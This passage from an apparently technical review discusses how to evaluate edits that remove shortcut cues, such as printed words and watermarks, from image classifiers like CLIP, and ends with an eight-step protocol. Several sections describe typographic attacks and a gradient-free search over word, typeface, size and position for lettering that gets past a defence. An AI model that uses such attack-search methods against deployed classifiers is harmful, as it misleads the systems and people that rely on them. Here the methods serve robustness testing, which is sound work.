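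By this measure, the edit to ViT-B is much better than a share of 73% suggests. The edited model still does 8.2 points worse on lettered photographs than on clean ones, but about 7 of those points remain when the letters are unreadable, and most of those 7 are probably due to the letters covering pixels. Readable letters still substantially harm the edited ViT-g's performance, however.

If the only goal is protection against printed words, blurring looks like the better choice. It changed accuracy on clean photographs by less than 0.3 points, and adding head removal brought almost no further gain in any model. But the detector has to run on every image, whereas an engineer removes the heads once. The comparison also covers only computer-printed words, and blurring can't address a cue such as a camera setting, because no detector can outline it.

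Accuracy can also miss a classifier's sensitivity to a cue, because it counts only changed answers. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained a ResNet-18 to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight added cues, including a coloured tint and a border. Randomising one cue rarely changed an answer, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed answers detected no cues in three of five training runs, while a test based on changes in the scores detected all eight.

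An evaluation of an edited classifier should therefore also record how far a printed word moves the scores. Let the lead be the score of the correct class minus the score of the class that the word names. Then

effect of the word = average of [lead without the word − lead with the word]

A word that shrinks the top class's lead from 5 to 1 does not change the classifier's answer on a clear photograph, but it may change it when the object is partly hidden.

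### How often the model answers with the written word

Suppose that two edited classifiers each get 70% of conflict images right. The first gives the written word as its answer in 25% of the images, and the second in 2%. Their accuracy is the same, but the first still reads the words, while most of the second's errors have some other cause. Some of these answers would occur without any text, so the useful figure is a difference:

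excess word answers = P(answer is the word, with the word printed) − P(same answer, without the word)

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) tried to stop misleading text in images from changing CLIP's answers. They looked for the connections between CLIP's components that carry this text to the answer. For each component involved, they estimated a direction from pairs of images with and without the attack, and subtracted that direction from the activations. They report that this can defend CLIP against typographic attacks. Counting how often CLIP answers with the written word before and after such an edit directly tests whether the word still affects the answer.

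When Liu and colleagues removed text heads from the image encoder of Gemma-3 12B, accuracy on questions about images containing written words barely rose. On the easiest set of questions, the model chose the written word 48.4% of the time before the edit and 47.4% afterwards, compared with 47.3% after removing random heads. The written word accounted for 98% of the edited model's errors, so the text was still influencing its answers. However, the questions were multiple choice, which made unrelated mistakes more likely to match the written word.

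Counting how often a model answers with the word written in the image misses text that pushes the model towards a class the text doesn't name. For example, dollar signs made CLIP answer "piggy bank", which this count would leave out.

The tests so far also use words chosen without regard to the edit. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker might get past their defence with extremely warped or very faint lettering. *Dyslexify* describes attacks tailored to its edit as infeasible, because an attacker can't use gradients to optimise a printed word. But a tester can search without gradients, by trying 50 combinations of word, typeface, size and position on each photograph and counting the photograph as a failure if any of them works. The resulting error rate would be higher than for one random word, and closer to what a determined attacker could achieve.

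### Whether the model can still read

If an edit removes the components that read text, the model should become worse at reading. To test this, the researchers behind *Dyslexify* gave CLIP pictures of single words from IIIT5K, a standard word-recognition collection, and had it choose the right word from a list. The small list has 50 candidates, so guessing would score 2%. The last column repeats the cost of readable words from the blurring experiment:

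| Model | Small list, before → after | Medium list, before → after | Share of small-list accuracy kept | Points that readable words still cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.5% → 25.0% | 29.2% → 11.4% | 45% | 1.0 |
| ViT-L | 65.8% → 35.5% | 35.8% → 15.3% | 54% | 2.1 |
| ViT-H | 63.5% → 51.3% | 35.0% → 26.4% | 81% | 4.7 |
| ViT-g | 65.1% → 51.4% | 37.3% → 27.3% | 79% | 9.7 |
| ViT-bigG | 74.8% → 54.5% | 45.1% → 29.4% | 73% | 1.9 |

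Every edited model can still read to some degree. The two models that kept the largest share of their reading ability are also the two that misleading words still harm most. ViT-bigG doesn't fit this pattern. Even after its reading score fell by 20.4 points, it reads better than the other models, but misleading words lower its classification score by less than 2 points.

A picture from IIIT5K shows little besides a word, so even a weak trace of the letters can decide the answer. In a photograph of a dog with a word on it, the same trace has to outweigh the evidence for the dog. Word recognition results therefore suggest what could happen in photographs where the object is small or blurred, but they don't predict the error rate on ordinary ones.

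The loss of reading ability is also a drawback, because it makes these edited models unsuitable for recognising shop signs or product labels. Liu and colleagues left the study of the corresponding loss from their own edit to future work.

Some of the remaining ability may come through the patch tokens. The edit does not change them, and any head the engineer kept can still copy text from them. An engineer should therefore test whichever output the finished system will use, since a good result on the class token is little evidence about the patch tokens.

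### Whether a probe can recover the cue

If a probe can still identify the printed word from a model's activations after an edit, the activations probably still contain some information about the word, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe could identify the word perfectly from a text unit whose weights to all the class scores are zero, even though that unit has no effect on any answer.

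A probe can also succeed by detecting something other than the cue. *Dyslexify* trained a linear classifier to tell photographs with artificially added words from ordinary ones, and it separated the two sets perfectly. But it classified many ordinary photographs with real lettering as free of text, because it had learned what the added words looked like. The attention of ViT-B's highest-scoring text head separated the two sets less well, with an AUC of 0.887, partly because that head also reacts to real watermarks.

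Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that probes can mislead when the cue and the label are correlated. If the word names the correct class in 90% of pictures, a probe can identify the word 90% of the time just by recognising the object. A high score after an edit would then not be evidence that the model still represents the word. They prove that a probe may rely partly on the object even when the word's own features are enough for a perfect score.

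The effect is easy to reproduce with two activations, one for the object and one for the word. A probe has to tell pictures of the word "truck" from pictures of the word "apple":

| Printed word | Object activation | Word activation |
|---|---|---|
| truck | 1 | 1 |
| truck | −1 | 3 |
| apple | −1 | −1 |
| apple | 1 | −3 |

The sign of the word activation is enough to separate the two groups, but standard training tends to find the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest example. That distance is 1 for a probe that uses only the word activation and 1.41 for a probe that gives both activations a weight of 0.71, so training tends to produce the second.

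Suppose an engineer removes the probe's direction to delete the word. A pure word signal, (0, 1), becomes (−0.5, 0.5). A classifier that used only the object activation did not respond to the word before this edit, but now it does.

Kumar and colleagues tested a method that repeatedly trains a linear probe for a concept and removes its direction. They applied it to text classifiers that had never used the concept. A good method would have left these classifiers unchanged, but on artificial sentences their accuracy eventually fell to the 50% expected from guessing. The usual precaution is to stop removing directions when accuracy starts to drop. In one setting, changing the concept in the input at that point shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any directions were removed.

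These experiments used text models, but the same geometry applies to image models. Removing a cue that a probe has found can therefore harm a classifier that didn't use it, so a fall in accuracy after removal doesn't prove that the classifier relied on the cue.

A probe for printed words works best on photographs with randomly assigned words, so that the object doesn't predict the word. Hufe and colleagues assigned words at random but probed only the unedited models, so it is unknown how much a probe could still recover from the class token after head removal. The word-recognition results suggest it could recover a good deal.

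### Whether other cues take over

An edit can make a classifier less sensitive to printed words but worse at classifying photographs with another misleading cue. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) studied this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, using a text cue they had discovered in ImageNet. Many of the training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters with the name of a carton factory or a contact person, but none of the validation photographs of cartons have one.

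Li and colleagues put a similar transparent watermark, which repeated the Chinese word for "shortcut", on the centre of every validation photograph. A ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. On average across all the models they compared, overall accuracy fell by 10.7 points and accuracy on cartons rose by 26.7. Even CLIP models not trained on ImageNet gained 12 to 16 points on cartons, probably because carton photographs on the web carry such watermarks too.

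The overall drop in accuracy is a poor measure of the shortcut. In the ResNet-50, accuracy fell by 26.7 points but the average probability of "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so the watermark must also have disturbed recognition in other ways. The gain in accuracy on cartons is more specific to the cue, but it is a coarse measure because each of the 50 validation photographs of cartons counts for two points.

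To see what happens when one of two cues disappears, Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a collection of city and country cars. Each car stands on a city or country background next to a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Both cues match the type of car in 95% of the training images. The table shows how many points of accuracy a classifier loses, compared with its average on images with the usual correlations, when a cue misleads:

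| Training method | Background misleads | Second object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Last-layer retraining, background labels only | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Group DRO, second-object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Last-layer retraining, second-object labels only | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
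| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Every method that targeted one cue made the other cue, on its own, more harmful. For example, Group DRO with background labels more than doubled the drop in accuracy caused by the second object. The side effects were much smaller on ImageNet. Training the last layer on photographs with altered textures raised the gain from the watermark on cartons from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three photographs.

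Last Layer Ensemble, Li and colleagues' own method, largely avoids the problem. It trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered image, such as one with a swapped background, and another classifier determines how much weight each layer's output gets. The engineer has to know all the cues in advance but doesn't have to label them in the training images.

Alavi offers an explanation for the side effect. In a simplified linear model, the core feature contributes an amount *s*_core to the score, and each cue *j* that the model still uses adds or subtracts an amount *s*ⱼ:

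score = *s*_core + (sum of *s*ⱼ over cues that point to the right class) − (sum of *s*ⱼ over cues that point to a wrong one)

Suppose a classifier's answer is right when its score is above zero. The core feature adds 1.5 to the score. The background adds 2 and a watermark adds 1 when they support the right answer, and they subtract the same amounts when they mislead. In a photograph where only the background misleads, the score is 1.5 + 1 − 2 = 0.5, and the answer is right. Removing the watermark's influence lowers the score to −0.5 and makes the answer wrong, because the watermark had been cancelling part of the background's influence. If both cues mislead, the removal raises the score from −1.5 to −0.5, so the worst case improves even though the answer is still wrong.

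The weight on the background doesn't change in this example. Deleting a text unit could therefore have the same side effect without further training, although none of the methods in the table deletes units. The rule also implies that removing a cue never makes the worst case worse, but this holds only if the core feature keeps its full strength, and deleting a mixed unit weakens that feature.

Alavi's experiment on photographs agrees with the rule. He added a semi-transparent watermark to Waterbirds-style pictures as a second cue, and trained a ResNet-50 on versions in which one or both cues were random. Accuracy is in per cent:

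| Cue made random | Only the background misleads | Only the watermark misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | – | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| Watermark | 86.2 | – | 85.8 |
| Both | – | – | 98.2 |

Randomising either cue greatly improved accuracy on the worst group but lowered it on pictures where only the other cue was misleading. Seeing both the benefit and the side effect requires looking at the middle columns as well as the worst group.

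Two cues are still a simple case. *MiMu* (2025), which describes a method for reducing several shortcuts at once in transformers, calls the effects of interactions between shortcuts unknown. Any such table also leaves out cues that nobody has identified. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that avoiding the known shortcuts doesn't show that a model uses meaningful features.

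### Whether the cue returns with further training

Engineers often train a finished model further on their own images. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that deletes units or heads from an image classifier, trains it further and measures whether sensitivity to the cue returns. More generally, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* says it is unclear how to mitigate shortcuts when a model has general training followed by specialised training.

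Under the training rule described earlier, a last-layer weight changes in proportion to the activation of its unit. If an engineer holds a text unit at zero, further training leaves its outgoing weights unchanged. But mixed units and undeleted copies remain active, and training can strengthen them or build new text detectors in earlier layers. If the engineer instead sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero, the unit stays active, and training can restore those weights directly.

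Further training would reward the model for reading text again if the new images contain correct class names, but not if the names are random. The edited CLIP models could probably relearn the cue quickly, because their patch tokens still encode the text.

The watermark results of Li and colleagues contain a hint. They compared two ways of adapting SWAG, a family of models that had already trained on 3.6 billion images, to ImageNet. One trains only the last layer and the other trains the whole network. The figures show how many points the watermark added to accuracy on cartons:

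| Model size | Last layer trained | Whole network trained |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 18 | 24 |
| ViT-L | 6 | 20 |
| ViT-H | 8 | 18 |

The carton shortcut was stronger at all three sizes when the whole network was trained on data containing the cue. However, the differences are only three to seven photographs each, and none of these models had been edited to remove the cue. Overall accuracy on watermarked photographs also fell less when the whole network was trained. Still, an edit may not survive training on images where the cue helps predict the label.

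### A protocol for a careful evaluation

The following steps are for a classifier that relies on printed words. With small changes they suit any cue that an experimenter can add to a photograph.

1. Divide the photographs into a selection set and a test set. Before deleting anything, write down the measures, the reference and the stopping rule.
2. Make several versions of each photograph: without text, with a wrong word, with the same word blurred, and with a meaningless mark of the same size and colour. Assign the wrong words at random.
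3. Rank the units or heads on the selection set by how much their removal helps on photographs with wrong words. Stop when a wrong word reduces the correct class's lead no more than the meaningless mark does, or when accuracy on text-free photographs has fallen by one point. The mark has to resemble the cue. When Alavi used simple pixel changes for comparison, his test wrongly accepted 10 of 30 irrelevant edits, but it accepted none when he compared them with edits of the same kind.
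4. Delete at least 20 random sets of the same size from the same layers. One set is not enough. In Liu and colleagues' ViT-B, the effect of removing random heads ranged from a loss of 35.9 points on lettered photographs to a gain of 11.8.
5. Apply the whole procedure to a second classifier that trained without the cue. As Kumar and colleagues recommend, check that the procedure doesn't make this classifier start to use the cue. Its accuracy before the edit is also a good reference, because it includes core features that the first classifier may never have learned. If the edited classifier gets 60% of conflict images right and this one gets 75%, Kumar and colleagues' spuriousness score is 1 − 60/75 = 0.20, where zero would mean no remaining shortfall.
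6. Use the test set once. Report accuracy with and without words, the excess of word answers, the effect on the scores, and accuracy for every combination of known cues. Give a range for each gain. On the 110 photographs in PAINT, one of Liu and colleagues' edits to ViT-L gained 6.4 points, but the 95% range ran from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 15.5.
7. Search for lettering that gets past the edit by varying the word, typeface, size, position and contrast, and include handwriting.
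8. Repeat the procedure on networks trained from different starting weights. Run the tests again after any further training, and whenever another system starts to use a different output of the model.
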